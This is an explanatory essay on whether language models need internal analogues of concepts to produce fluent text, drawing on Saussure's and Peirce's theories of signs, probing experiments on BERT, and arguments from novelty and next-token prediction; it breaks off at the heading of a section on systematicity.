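# Do language models need internal counterparts of concepts to produce fluent language? Signs, signifiers and the statistics of text

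## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which their developers first train on enormous collections of text. Given the words "The postman knocked, and the dog began to", such a model will very probably continue with "bark". Two readers can agree that "bark" is right but disagree about what produced it. One says that the model must contain something corresponding to the concept DOG (capitals mark a concept, quotation marks a word), an internal state that combines what the sentence implies about the animal and is used to predict the next word. The other says that "dog" and "bark" occur together in so much text that a detailed enough record of such patterns is enough to produce the word, and that talk of concepts adds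 nothing.

Researchers hold versions of both views. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) argues that models form representations with central features of human concepts. Millière and Buckner (2026) cite the philosopher Titus in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, who holds that models' sensitivity to statistical properties explains their behaviour better than any grasp of meaning does.

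### Sign, signifier, signified, referent

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. In *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which Charles Bally and Albert Sechehaye edited from his lectures, he held that a word joins a concept to a sound pattern, both of them psychological, and rejected the idea that a language is a list of names for things. In the case of "dog", the signifier is the sound pattern or, by extension, the written word. The signified is the concept DOG, and the sign is the two together. The animal itself, which later writers call the referent, is not part of the sign.

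The relevant contrast is therefore between signifier and signified. On Saussure's definition, a sign without a concept is not a sign, so the common claim that a language model has "only signs" and no concepts misuses the term. Saussure himself complained that people often call the form alone a "sign", forgetting that it is called one only because it carries a concept. Writers still confuse these terms. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2026) relays an argument that signifiers are not accessible to language models, but signifiers are the one thing a model trained on text certainly has, so the argument presumably concerns signifieds.

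Saussure also held that the bond between the two sides is arbitrary. On one side of a border the signified OX has the signifier *bœuf*, on the other *Ochs*, and neither sounds any more like an ox. This matters for a system that gets nothing but text. Nothing in the letters d-o-g hints at barking, so whatever the system picks up about dogs has to come from the way "dog" is arranged among other words. (Saussure's theory of value, on which a sign owes its worth to its differences from other signs, makes that sound less hopeless.)

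### What a language model does

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector). At this stage, "dog" has the same embedding in "the dog began to" as in "hot dog".

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them using the surrounding text. It does this mainly through attention, which computes for each token a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets information about "class" flow into the vector for "it". Every layer runs several of these operations in parallel, and some specialise, for instance in linking verbs to their subjects. By the last layer, the vector for the final token contains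 information from much of the preceding text.

From that vector the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each candidate for position *i* given everything before it. A separate rule picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and runs the whole procedure again.

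The model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, come from training. The training program gives the model a stretch of real text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If "bark" comes next and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the error is about 0.5; if it gave 0.01, the error is about 4.6. Repeating this over trillions of words produces what engineers call a base model, without anyone writing in a rule about dogs.

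Developers then train the base model further, on sample requests with good answers and on human rankings of its responses. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold everything else, so it is not a filter that can be detached. A finished chatbot is therefore a product of human judgements as well as text prediction, and training data increasingly include more than text, so base models trained only on text give cleaner evidence on the question about concepts. The training task also does not settle what goes on inside a model. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer, from the fact that a model learned by predicting tokens, that predicting tokens is all it does. Both readers of the dog sentence can accept the whole account above, but they disagree about what the revised vectors contain.

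### Fluency, and two kinds of competence

Fluency is the production of grammatical, connected text that fits its context. Fluent text can be false, and it can be badly reasoned.

Fluency also comes in degrees. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) collected continuations of "The meaning of life is" from successive generations of language models. A program trained on *Moby Dick*, which chose each word based on the two before it, produced "gulped and gone" and soon became ungrammatical. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, stayed grammatical but made less sense as it went on, producing phrases like "everything about being with people". The continuations from GPT-3 and GPT-4 could pass for a person's. A claim that fluency does or doesn't need concepts means little unless it specifies which of these levels of fluency it is about.

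Mahowald and colleagues draw a distinction that helps here. Formal competence is getting the form of a language right: which strings could be words, how words combine, which words fit which slots. A speaker with formal competence says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep", although the singular "bedroom" stands next to the verb. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, and it draws on abilities that are not specific to language. They list four: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and social reasoning. Their motive for splitting the two comes from the human brain, where the regions that process language stay largely quiet during arithmetic or logic. (The labels vary between authors. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* seems to use "functional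 competence" for skills that Mahowald and colleagues would call formal.)

A model can also handle the form of language better than its meaning. Mahowald and colleagues cite work on sentences such as "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", in which models recognised the correct form but had trouble inferring that if the syntax improves, the semantics does too. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* (2026) followed a model through its training and found that it began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no matching jump on five tests of mathematics, knowledge and common sense. This suggests a similar gap, but a school mathematics test is a crude way to detect whether a model has some rudimentary state for DOG.

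It is less clear whether the distinction matches a division inside the models. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) isolated the small sub-networks, or circuits, that five models use for ten tasks. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another. Formal circuits did, however, perform better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Hanna and colleagues also note that later training has markedly improved models' reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues, who last revised their text in April 2024, were therefore describing an earlier generation of models when they judged functional competence to be patchy.

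The concept DOG belongs partly to formal competence and partly to functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and how they combine as formal, and general conceptual knowledge, which a person could also use to make sense of a picture, as functional. Putting "bark" after "the dog began to" might need only formal competence. A long story needs more, because a dog that runs away in the first paragraph cannot be lying by the fire in the third unless somebody has brought it home. A text with this contradiction no longer fits its context, so it is no longer fluent in the full sense. Mahowald and colleagues say that an average conversation requires all four functional abilities. The longer and more varied the text, the harder it is to separate fluency from knowledge and the tracking of situations. A good part of the disagreement between the two readers may come from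 one of them thinking of sentences and the other of conversations.

### Four tests for a concept-like state

It is more useful to ask whether a model has an internal analogue of a concept than whether it has a signified, because Saussure's signifieds are psychological and nobody has shown that a model has a psychology. An internal analogue of a concept is a state inside the model that carries information about a category or property, that the model uses to produce output, that can be wrong, and that recurs across wordings and combinations. Millière and Buckner set out the first three requirements, drawing on theories of mental representation and on the philosopher Harding, who turned them into tests for language models. They use grammatical number (singular or plural) as an example, which is a good practice case because nobody disputes the right answer.

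**Information.** When a model reads "The keys to the cabinet", some state inside it should indicate that the subject is plural. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, recall the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict standard for carrying information, under which a state carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true, given the state and normal background conditions, is 1. A state that met this standard would never be mistaken, so the standard is a poor fit for anything resembling a concept. Looser, statistical standards allow for error. In practice, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts "singular" or "plural" from the model's internal numbers, and test it on new sentences.

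A network can contain information without **using** it. To test whether a network uses information about grammatical number, researchers remove that information, leave the rest as intact as they can, and check whether verb agreement gets worse. Lasri and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this with BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Agreement got worse, and Millière and Buckner count this as strong evidence that BERT had been relying on the information.

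Suppose the model makes an error and continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Its internal state may have wrongly encoded the subject as singular, or it may have encoded the plural correctly and a later step went wrong. The probe can distinguish these cases. If it indicates "singular", the experimenter can push the state towards "plural" and check whether the model now produces "are". If it does, the error was in the state.

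Philosophers discuss a frog whose neurons fire at flies and occasionally at bees. Firing at a bee counts as a mistake, rather than a correct signal of "fly or bee", only because the neurons' function is to detect flies. Evolution determines that function in the frog, and training might do the same in a model, where the weights that track the subject's number were kept because tracking it improved predictions. Millière and Buckner therefore treat the flipping experiment as a diagnostic that presupposes some such account of function, not as proof on its own that a state can be right or wrong.

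**Recurrence** means that the same internal state serves wherever the concept applies. For number, the same state should serve for keys, dogs and ideas, near the verb or far from it, in sense and in nonsense. A state that works only for "keys" is closer to a habit than to a concept. The philosopher Gareth Evans placed a similar requirement on thought, the generality constraint, under which anyone who can think that Rex is hungry and that Felix is asleep must also be able to think that Rex is asleep. A closely related property of language is systematicity, which means, for example, that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". *Does BERT really agree?* (Lasri and colleagues, 2022) tested recurrence for number with grammatical but meaningless sentences such as "Colourless green ideas that cook the door sleep furiously". BERT passed only partly, because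 its success depended on the particular words in the sentence when a distracting noun came between subject and verb. Demanding a perfect pass would be harsh, since Mahowald and colleagues report that some of GPT-2's apparent agreement failures were on sentences that people also find hard.

The same four tests apply to DOG. A probe should find a common state behind "dog", "spaniel" and "the puppy next door". Changing that state to the one for CAT should turn "bark" into "meow". If a text about sharks mentions a pup and the model gives it a wagging tail, the model's state for "pup" should be the one for DOG. The state should also still work in contexts where dogs rarely appear, such as a story in which a dog runs for mayor.

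A sceptic can still point to one difference between grammatical number and the concept DOG. Number is a feature of language, and tracking it plainly helps a model predict text, whereas DOG is about animals. A state that passes every test above might have the function of tracking dogs, or only of tracking the kinds of passage in which "dog" and related words appear. The experiments on number do not show which.

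### Three questions

The dispute over the barking dog conflates three questions that need different evidence: whether fluency requires concept-like states, whether current models have them, and whether having them would amount to meaning or understanding.

Even if every model ever built had such states, that would not show that fluency requires them. A single fluent system without them would show that it doesn't. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one in 1981: a machine that could carry on any conversation by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. If a merely conceivable system is enough, fluency does not require such states. But no such table could exist in practice, and Millière and Buckner point out that real models can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. The question worth arguing about is therefore whether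 systems of feasible size need such states to handle sentences they have not encountered before.

Whether current models have such states is an empirical question, and the four tests are criteria for answering it. A model could easily have them for some concepts but not others, or a large model could have them while a small one that writes passable sentences does not.

Whether an internal state has meaning is a further question. Someone who thinks a concept's content lies in its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference and in relation to other concepts, may find that a state passing all four tests has most of what meaning requires, but someone who thinks meaning requires grounding, a connection between words and the things they are about, can accept every experimental result and still deny that the state has meaning. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026) treats separately which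 competences models possess and whether those competences suffice for semantic understanding. None of the three answers would settle whether a model is conscious.

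## What the theory of signs says about a system trained only on text

Whether Saussure's theory of the sign implies that language models need concepts depends on the details. His definition of a word as a form joined to a concept seems to imply that anything that uses words must have concepts. But he also held that concepts get their content from the language they belong to, and a large language model has been trained on more of a language than any person will ever encounter.

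### Form and concept

Saussure called the bond between signifier and signified arbitrary, meaning that nothing in a concept determines the particular form that signifies it. Individual speakers still cannot change a sign once a community has settled on it. He was wary of calling words symbols, because a symbol has some natural connection to what it stands for, as scales suit justice in a way that a chariot would not. He gave little weight to words that imitate sounds, because they are few, they differ between languages (English has "bow-wow" where French has *ouaoua*), and some only seem to imitate anything. French *glas*, a death knell, may sound like tolling, but it comes from Latin *classicum*, a trumpet call.

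Saussure's claim about concepts is more radical. He held that without words, thought is a shapeless mass in which nothing is distinct, and that sound is just as shapeless. A language divides both at once, and he compared them to the two sides of a sheet of paper, since nobody can cut the front without cutting the back. On this view, people do not have separate ideas of a sheep and a tree before a language gives them the words. Gasparov (2017), in *Lost and not found*, lists as one of Saussure's two fundamental principles the idea that neither the form nor the meaning of a sign exists outside their relation to each other.

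Saussure's main evidence is that words rarely have exact equivalents in other languages, whereas labels for ready-made ideas would. This is good evidence that languages divide things up differently, but much weaker evidence that nothing is distinct before language, since a sheepdog can tell a sheep from a tree without words for either.

### Value

Saussure's best-known example of value is the French word *mouton*, which covers both the animal and its meat. *Mouton* and the English word "sheep" can signify the same thing, but they differ in value because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. French words for fear also depend on each other for their value. If *redouter* (dread) disappeared, its content would pass to *craindre* (fear) and *avoir peur* (be afraid). The same applies to grammar, where a Sanskrit plural differs in value from a French one because Sanskrit has a separate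 form for pairs, such as eyes or arms.

Saussure thought a concept is most precisely described as what the others are not. He wrote that in language there are only differences "without positive terms". People often quote this without the qualification that follows, which is that it holds for signifiers and signifieds taken separately, while the pairing of the two is a positive fact. He also compared a word with a knight in chess. If the knight gets lost, any object can replace it, even one that looks nothing like a knight, as long as the players give it the same value.

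Saussure held that words stand in two kinds of relation. Syntagmatic relations hold between a word and the words before and after it in a sentence. Associative relations hold between a word and others that speakers group with it in memory. For example, *enseignement* (teaching) brings to mind *enseigner* (teach), *éducation*, and also *armement* (armament), which merely has the same ending. A language model's training involves something close to both, because the model takes in the preceding words and ranks all the words that could come next. This resemblance is the main reason people bring up Saussure in discussions of language models.

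### What Peirce adds

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) divided the sign into three parts. The sign vehicle, which he called the representamen, is the perceptible thing, such as a word or a column of smoke. The object is what the vehicle stands for. The interpretant is the sign's effect on an interpreter, for example a hiker's thought that the forest is on fire. An interpretant can act as a new sign with its own interpretant (the hiker shouts "Fire!" and someone else runs), so interpretation can continue indefinitely.

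Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025), in *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, explain a further distinction of Peirce's. The immediate object is the object as the sign presents it, and the dynamic object is the object as it is independently of any sign. In a story about a dog next door, the immediate object is the dog as the story describes it, and the dynamic object is the actual animal. Peirce's theory includes the actual animal, which Saussure's leaves out, so we can use it to state an objection that is hard to state in Saussure's terms, namely that a model trained only on text has never had contact with dogs.

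Peirce also distinguished signs by how they connect with their objects. An icon resembles its object, as a portrait does. An index has a real connection with it, as smoke has with fire, and a symbol depends on convention, as most words do. A text-only model works almost entirely with symbols. Its training text still has an indirect connection with the world, because people wrote about dogs partly because they had met them. Whether that connection is enough is a question about grounding.

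Peirce's interpretant, the effect a sign has on an interpreter, is an easier requirement for a language model to meet. Thellefsen and colleagues treat the model's processing of a request, together with its reply, as an interpretant of that request. They attribute this to statistical pattern matching, not conscious understanding, and add that the reply then becomes a new sign for the user to interpret. A model can therefore plausibly produce an interpretant without proof that it has a mind. But this makes the interpretant a poor test for concepts, since almost any system that responds to words would pass.

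### Signifiers without signifieds

Several writers have turned to semiotics, the study of signs, as an alternative to treating models as minds. Picca (2025) recommends this change in *Not Minds, but Signs*. Writers who take this approach still disagree about what a model contains.

In *Beyond Tokens*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Silva (2025) argues that language models have mastered signifiers but lack signifieds. In Silva's account, tokens serve as signifiers, and models learn their order and relations but have nothing that works as a stable concept. In Peirce's terms, they also lack a connection to the dynamic object. Silva therefore proposes "Large Semiosis Models", which would add explicit representations of concepts and link them to an environment.

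Silva's main illustration is a scene in which a baseball player grips a wooden bat while a brown bat flies out of the shadows. Silva expects a capable model to say correctly which one the player gripped, but argues that it would do so without having two concepts, because "player" and "gripped" so often appear in text with the sporting sense of "bat". The replies in *Beyond Tokens* are ones Silva considers likely, not test results. The bigger problem is that Silva takes both the model's success and its potential for failure as evidence that it works on signifiers alone. If both count as evidence, no answer could count against the view.

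Finding separate states inside a model for the two senses of "bat" would count against Silva's claim that models have no internal analogues of concepts, provided each state passed the four tests for a concept-like state. *Beyond Tokens* does not look for such states. Its case that the signified is missing rests largely on inferring what models lack from how they learn, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

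Silva also grants that models learn Saussure's value, and that a signified is mainly a matter of what it is not. It is then unclear what the models still lack. Silva answers that a real concept of a bird includes core properties, such as having feathers and laying eggs, and lets us reason that a penguin is a bird although it cannot fly. This may well be a better account of concepts than Saussure's. But it gives concepts positive content, which Saussure said they do not have, so what Silva finds missing is not quite a Saussurean signified.

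It is also hard to assign everything a model learns to the signifier. Signifiers differ from one another in sound or spelling, as "dog" differs from "dig" by a vowel. The forms "dog" and "hound" have almost nothing in common, yet they appear in similar sentences. A model that represents them as similar has learned something that the forms alone do not contain.

### Relations as part of the signified

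*Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (Vromen, 2024) starts from that observation and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Vromen wants a theory of meaning that requires neither reference to the world, which a text-trained model lacks, nor a mind, which would be hard to prove. Saussure's concept of value seems to meet both conditions. The codes that computers use to store letters as numbers represent only the signifier. Vromen treats the token as the signifier and its embedding as the signified, because the embedding's position among the other vectors depends on how the word relates to other words.

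Gastaldi (2021), in *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?*, considers a program that represents "house" by its position in a vocabulary of three million items, say number 542. This number gives no information about how the word relates to any other. Saussure rejected this picture of language as a list of names. When the program replaces the number with an embedding, the relations between words become part of how it represents each one. Gastaldi traces this idea through the American linguist Zellig Harris back to Saussure and his Danish successor Louis Hjelmslev. In *Computation and its Connotations*, a blog review, deontologistics recalls that word2vec, an early embedding program, looked like the clearest vindication of Saussure's structuralism anyone had produced.

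*The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) defines the meaning of a set of symbols as the shape fixed by the distances between each pair, like the shape of a constellation, whatever coordinates are used. This is a faithful translation of Saussure's value into geometry, but it also assumes a view of what "semantic" means for computers that a sceptic need not share. Vromen's argument has a similar weakness. Choosing a theory because it requires neither reference nor a mind makes it easy for a model to meet its conditions for meaning, but doesn't show that meaning requires neither.

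According to *Machines of Meaning* (2024), patterns of word use reflect aspects of the world because people establish meanings by using words, but it does not follow that a formal record of those patterns yields meaning, any more than a snapshot of the state of a human body does. This objection is fair, but it concerns only meaning. Even if a record of use falls short of meaning, it could still give a model states that serve some of the functions of concepts.

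A more specific gap lies in Saussure's own theory. Saussure described a language as a series of differences of sound combined with a series of differences of ideas. A model trained on text gets the differences of form directly, along with where each form occurs. It can recover much of the differences of ideas if the patterns of occurrence follow them closely, but will recover something distorted if the patterns follow them only loosely. The prospects look good for *mouton* and "sheep", because recipes and farming manuals use different words in English and the same word in French. Whether the patterns follow ideas this closely in general is an empirical question, but Vromen largely assumes that they do.

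Vromen recognizes that a fixed embedding is too rigid, since a single vector for "bat" cannot be the signified of both the animal and the club. Vromen's solution draws on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who argued that a written sign must be able to work without its writer, without its original reader and in contexts that neither foresaw, so no context fixes its meaning permanently. Vromen therefore redefines a word's meaning as a distribution over all its occurrences, which attention narrows to fit the sentence. This describes a modern model far better than a table of embeddings does. Vromen also connects the random sampling of tokens with the openness of meaning, which is less convincing. If a model sometimes writes "bark" and sometimes "growl", that shows that both words fit, not that either word's meaning is unsettled. Vromen leaves questions of truth and knowledge for another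 occasion.

Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, defends a related position in his book *Language Machines* (2025). In an interview with Manley for the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog, he said that the whole system of signs determines meaning, and that the ability to refer to things is a product of the system, not its foundation. He thinks language models produce real language, on the grounds that nobody can reliably tell their writing from a person's. But that shows only that the forms match, which a sceptic about signifieds already accepts.

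Weatherby does not claim that models have concepts. In Manley's interview, he speaks of numbers and words interacting "without concepts producing the interaction or the outputs". But he also credits the philosopher Beatrice Fazi, with whom he has developed some of his ideas, with the view that models contain a structuralist distribution of concepts. So two people who both take value to be relational can disagree about whether the relations inside a model count as concepts. *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines* (Kirschenbaum, 2025) quotes Weatherby's remark that "language is not thought or meaning as such". Saussure would have agreed that language is not thought, but his comparison of language to a sheet of paper makes it hard to see how a system could have one side of language without the other.

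### A single stream of relations

One can also argue that tokens are not signifiers at all. On this view, a person's word forms work like an index to a store of meanings, and learning words gives a child a way to reach into that store and rearrange its contents. People can also think about the forms themselves, as when someone asks what a word means. Human language therefore runs in two streams, one of forms and one of meanings. A token only mediates between letters and vectors, and the model has no separate store of meanings for it to point to. The model is then a single stream of relational meaning, and it is a mistake to ask which part of it is the signifier and which the signified.

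This reading avoids having to look for a signified in a table of embeddings, and it leaves open whether relational meaning is meaning in the ordinary sense. But it departs from Saussure on a crucial point, because he denied that a store of meanings exists before words. If he was right, people are also closer to having a single structure, and they differ less from models than this reading suggests.

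Whether tokens index nothing also depends on what happens after the lookup. Suppose "dog", "hound" and the French *chien* all lead a model into the same internal state, and that state can lead to any of the three words. The different forms would then give access to something they share, which is what an index does. The single-stream reading describes a model's entry point well, but we can't infer from it what the later layers contain.

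### The argument in premises

The view that fluent language requires signifieds can borrow its structure from Saussure:

1. Language consists of signs.
2. Every sign has a signified.
3. The model produces language.
4. Therefore, the model has signifieds.

Premise 2 is true by definition, so we cannot use it to learn what is inside a machine. If a form without a concept is not a sign, a sceptic can say that the model produces only strings of signifiers that look exactly like language. Premise 3 would then be false, and insisting on it without evidence would assume the conclusion.

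One could instead take "language" in premise 3 in its everyday sense, as text that English speakers read and understand. Premise 3 is then plainly true, but it uses "language" in a different sense from premise 1, where the word meant what Saussure called *langue*, the system of signs that a community shares. A model's output is closer to *parole*, individual acts of speaking in which, according to Saussure, a speaker wilfully uses the system to express thoughts. Calling the output *parole* in his full sense would again assume that the model has thoughts to express.

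Even if the wording were consistent, the conclusion would not follow. From premises 1 to 3 it follows that the model produces things that have signifieds. To get from there to premise 4, the argument needs something like this:

3a. Whatever produces signs has their signifieds.

Premise 3a is false as stated. A printing press produces signs, and so does a singer who has learned an Italian aria by ear without knowing Italian. The obvious reply is that the press and the singer copy, while a language model composes sentences that nobody has written before. A much more plausible premise would be that whatever composes new text to fit new contexts has the signifieds of the words it uses. But this is a claim about what composition requires, and Saussure's definitions don't settle whether it is true. It amounts to saying that fluency requires concepts, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

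### Whose signified?

The gap between premises 3 and 4 leaves open whether the signified has to be in the producer, the reader, or the community that uses the language.

In Saussure's account, conversation takes at least two people. A concept in one person's brain calls up the image of a sound, the sound travels to the other person, and there the process runs in reverse, from sound to concept. A text that began with no concept would lack the first step. But Saussure was describing how people talk to each other, and he had no reason to ask whether the process could start without that step.

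If a system trained only on text can produce fluent language without concepts, the reader may supply the signified. Somebody who reads "the dog began to bark" thinks of a barking dog whether a person or a program wrote it, much as people understand an inscription whose author is unknown. This explains why a model's output means something to us, but not why the output is coherent. A charitable reader can find sense in a stray sentence but cannot make a long story consistent. Something in the system that produces the story has to keep track of where each character is, and there is dispute over whether that something resembles a concept.

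The third possibility is that signifieds belong to the community. Saussure wrote that language is never complete in any one speaker and "exists perfectly only within a collectivity". He also wrote that an individual cannot fix a single value. Millions of members of such a collectivity wrote the model's training text, and their concepts helped determine which words they put together. On this view, the model can produce genuine signs without having signifieds of its own, because they already exist in English. Fluent text would still require concepts, since people without them would never have written the training text, but the concepts would not have to be in the model.

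That is the most attractive way for a sceptic to accept premises 1 to 3 and reject 4. One difficulty is that Saussure's collectivity is a collection of brains, and the associations that make up a language are in those brains. He also remarked that when we hear a language we don't know, we perceive the sounds but "remain outside the social fact". A sceptic can say that the model is in the same position. An opponent can answer that people learn dead languages from texts, as Saussure noted, and that a model produces English far better than someone who hears it without knowing the language. The comparison with dead languages is limited, though, because a student of Latin already speaks another language and knows what a sheep is.

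### Why both sides can quote Saussure

Those who deny that models have signifieds draw on Saussure's account of the individual sign. He held that both sides of a sign are psychological and that a form counts as a sign only because it carries a concept. They can also cite his description of speech, in which a speaker starts from a concept and then produces the word. Those who see at least part of the signified in a model draw on his account of language as a system. He held that ideas do not exist ready-made before language and that a word's value comes from the other words around it, just as a chess piece can be made of anything as long as it keeps its role in the game.

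Saussure's comparison of a word with a five-franc coin bears most directly on their disagreement. To know what the coin is worth, he wrote, one has to know that it will buy a certain amount of something different, such as bread, and how it compares with other coins, such as a one-franc piece. Likewise, a speaker can exchange a word for an idea, which supports the sceptics, and compare it with other words, which supports their opponents. Saussure held that a value requires both.

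A model trained on text has had every opportunity to compare words with one another. Saussure never had to ask whether comparison alone can produce ideas to exchange those words for, because every speaker he described already had both.

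## The case that fluent language requires concepts

Saussure's definitions don't settle whether a system that composes new text to fit new contexts must have concepts. Three other arguments that it must are based on what fluent speakers can do rather than on what a sign is.

### Novelty

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes granted that we might conceive of a machine that imitates human speech, but he denied that it could give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", as even the dullest person can. Millière and Buckner open their survey with this denial.

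The important word is "whatever". In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. As Block recounts in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a user who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might be asked what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. But ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

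A stock of fixed replies runs out because the number of possible texts grows so quickly with length. Suppose that ten words would be acceptable at each point in a passage. There are then 100 acceptable two-word passages and 10²⁰ acceptable twenty-word ones. A very large training corpus has about 10¹³ tokens. If we count each token as a word, at most one twenty-word passage starts at each token, so the corpus contains no more than 10¹³ such passages. Even if all of them were acceptable and none were repeated, they would cover only one acceptable passage in ten million.

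The figure of ten is a guess. With three acceptable words at each point, there are only about 3.5 billion twenty-word passages, which such a corpus could in principle contain. But there are about 10¹⁹ forty-word passages, which is far too many. The guess affects how long passages can be before a corpus cannot contain them all, but for any plausible guess that length is short compared with a story or a conversation.

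Models also have little room to store their training text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that Google's PaLM 2 has 340 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, more than ten for each number. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, but they cannot generate all their text that way.

A fluent model must therefore generalise, treating a context it has never encountered as similar in some respect to contexts it has. We cannot determine from the arithmetic which respect that is. Given "The whippet slipped its lead and", a model might continue with "ran" because "whippet" puts it into the state it uses for dogs in general, or because "ran" often comes shortly after "slipped" and "lead". Both are generalisations, but only the first involves anything like a concept. Short fragments, unlike whole passages, are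 also few enough to store. If there are ten acceptable words at each position, there are only 100,000 five-word passages, and a program could string together stored pieces of that length. Such programs soon become incoherent, but they too write sentences that nobody has written before.

Careful sceptics accept that models generalise. Millière and Buckner describe the view that models interpolate, which means they do well on cases sufficiently similar to their training examples and fail on others. Supporters of this view point out that performance can collapse when the wording of a task changes superficially, which is good evidence that models often rely on wording. But the view depends on what counts as similar. If a model treats a story about a whippet as similar to one about a spaniel because both are about dogs, it is interpolating, but it is also using something like the concept DOG.

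### Prediction

The best-known version of the second argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. He gave it the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). Sutskever asked his listeners to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, in which the task is to predict the criminal's name just before the detective announces it on the last page. He argued that as a system gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text increases. Huang added that this requires "a fair amount of reasoning". Sutskever replied that reasoning is not very well defined, and that models' reasoning still lagged behind some of their other abilities.

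Behind the example is an idea about compression. A program can make a text file smaller by giving short codes to tokens it expects and long codes to tokens that surprise it. With an ideal code, a token to which the model gave probability *p* takes up

log₂(1/*p*) bits,

which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 10 bits for 1/1000. This is the same quantity as the training error, in different units, so a model that predicts better could also store the same text in less space. Sutskever thinks that compressing text really well requires finding out what produced it. In the interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said of what a model learns that "it is statistics but what is statistics?", and answered that compressing those statistics requires understanding what in the world creates them.

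NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), the company's summary of the conversation with Huang, quotes him as saying that a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". People are part of that process, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models therefore imitate the simplified model of the world that people use, rather than the physical world. For example, a novelist writes "bark" partly because she is thinking of a dog, so her concept is among the causes of the text, and a model that recovers it will predict her words better. However, the analysis in *I Predict Therefore I Am* relies on hidden variables that stand for such human abstractions, so it assumes from the start that something like these abstractions helps produce text.

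How much the argument proves depends on how good the prediction has to be. Suppose a model predicted perfectly, so that its probabilities always matched the true odds given the text so far. Suppose also that two versions of a novel differ only in chapter three, where one gives the gardener an alibi and the other gives the niece one. If this changes who probably did it, the model must be in a different internal state by the last page of each version, because a single state can yield only one set of probabilities. Perfect prediction therefore requires the model to carry this information and use it, but doesn't require the same state to recur across novels. A model could in principle have a separate state for every novel, with nothing in common between the states for different novels in which the gardener is guilty, and still predict perfectly.

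Real models predict well but not perfectly, and solving the crime reduces training error very little. If there are six equally likely suspects, a model that guesses gives the right name a probability of 1/6, for a log loss of about 1.8. Working out the answer could bring this close to 0, but averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is an improvement of about 0.00002 per token. A model could also get part of this improvement more easily, by learning that the culprit is seldom the first person the police arrest.

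But a record of who did what helps to predict much more than the last page, including which character "she" refers to, who can answer a question asked in the library, and who will be surprised to hear about the will. A state that tracks the gardener could improve thousands of predictions in one book. Sutskever mentions an early example of such a broadly useful state. OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units came to track whether the review was favourable. Training favours such states because they improve prediction, but this doesn't show that good prediction requires them.

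Detective novels are also unusual because their writers deliberately make shallow guesses fail, which people writing recipes and news reports do not. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) explains that the genre's rules of fair play demand a coherent story that still leaves the reader with a challenge. A model's overall score at predicting words would not show whether it had followed the plot. Underwood (2024), in *can language models predict the next twist in a story*, points out that a model that fails to predict Jane Austen's next sentence may just be bad at Regency style. He gives a model a recap and a passage of about 900 words, asks it what will happen next, and compares its answer with the summary it writes after reading the next passage.

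The biggest problem with Sutskever's example is that a model can write fluently without predicting correctly. If it names the niece when the gardener did it, the prediction is wrong but the sentence is still fluent. The text stops being fluent if the niece died in chapter two, or if the detective then explains the crime using a letter that nobody in the book wrote. The example would work better if the model had to write the detective's whole explanation, because a fluent explanation has to fit everything that came before it.

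### Systematicity

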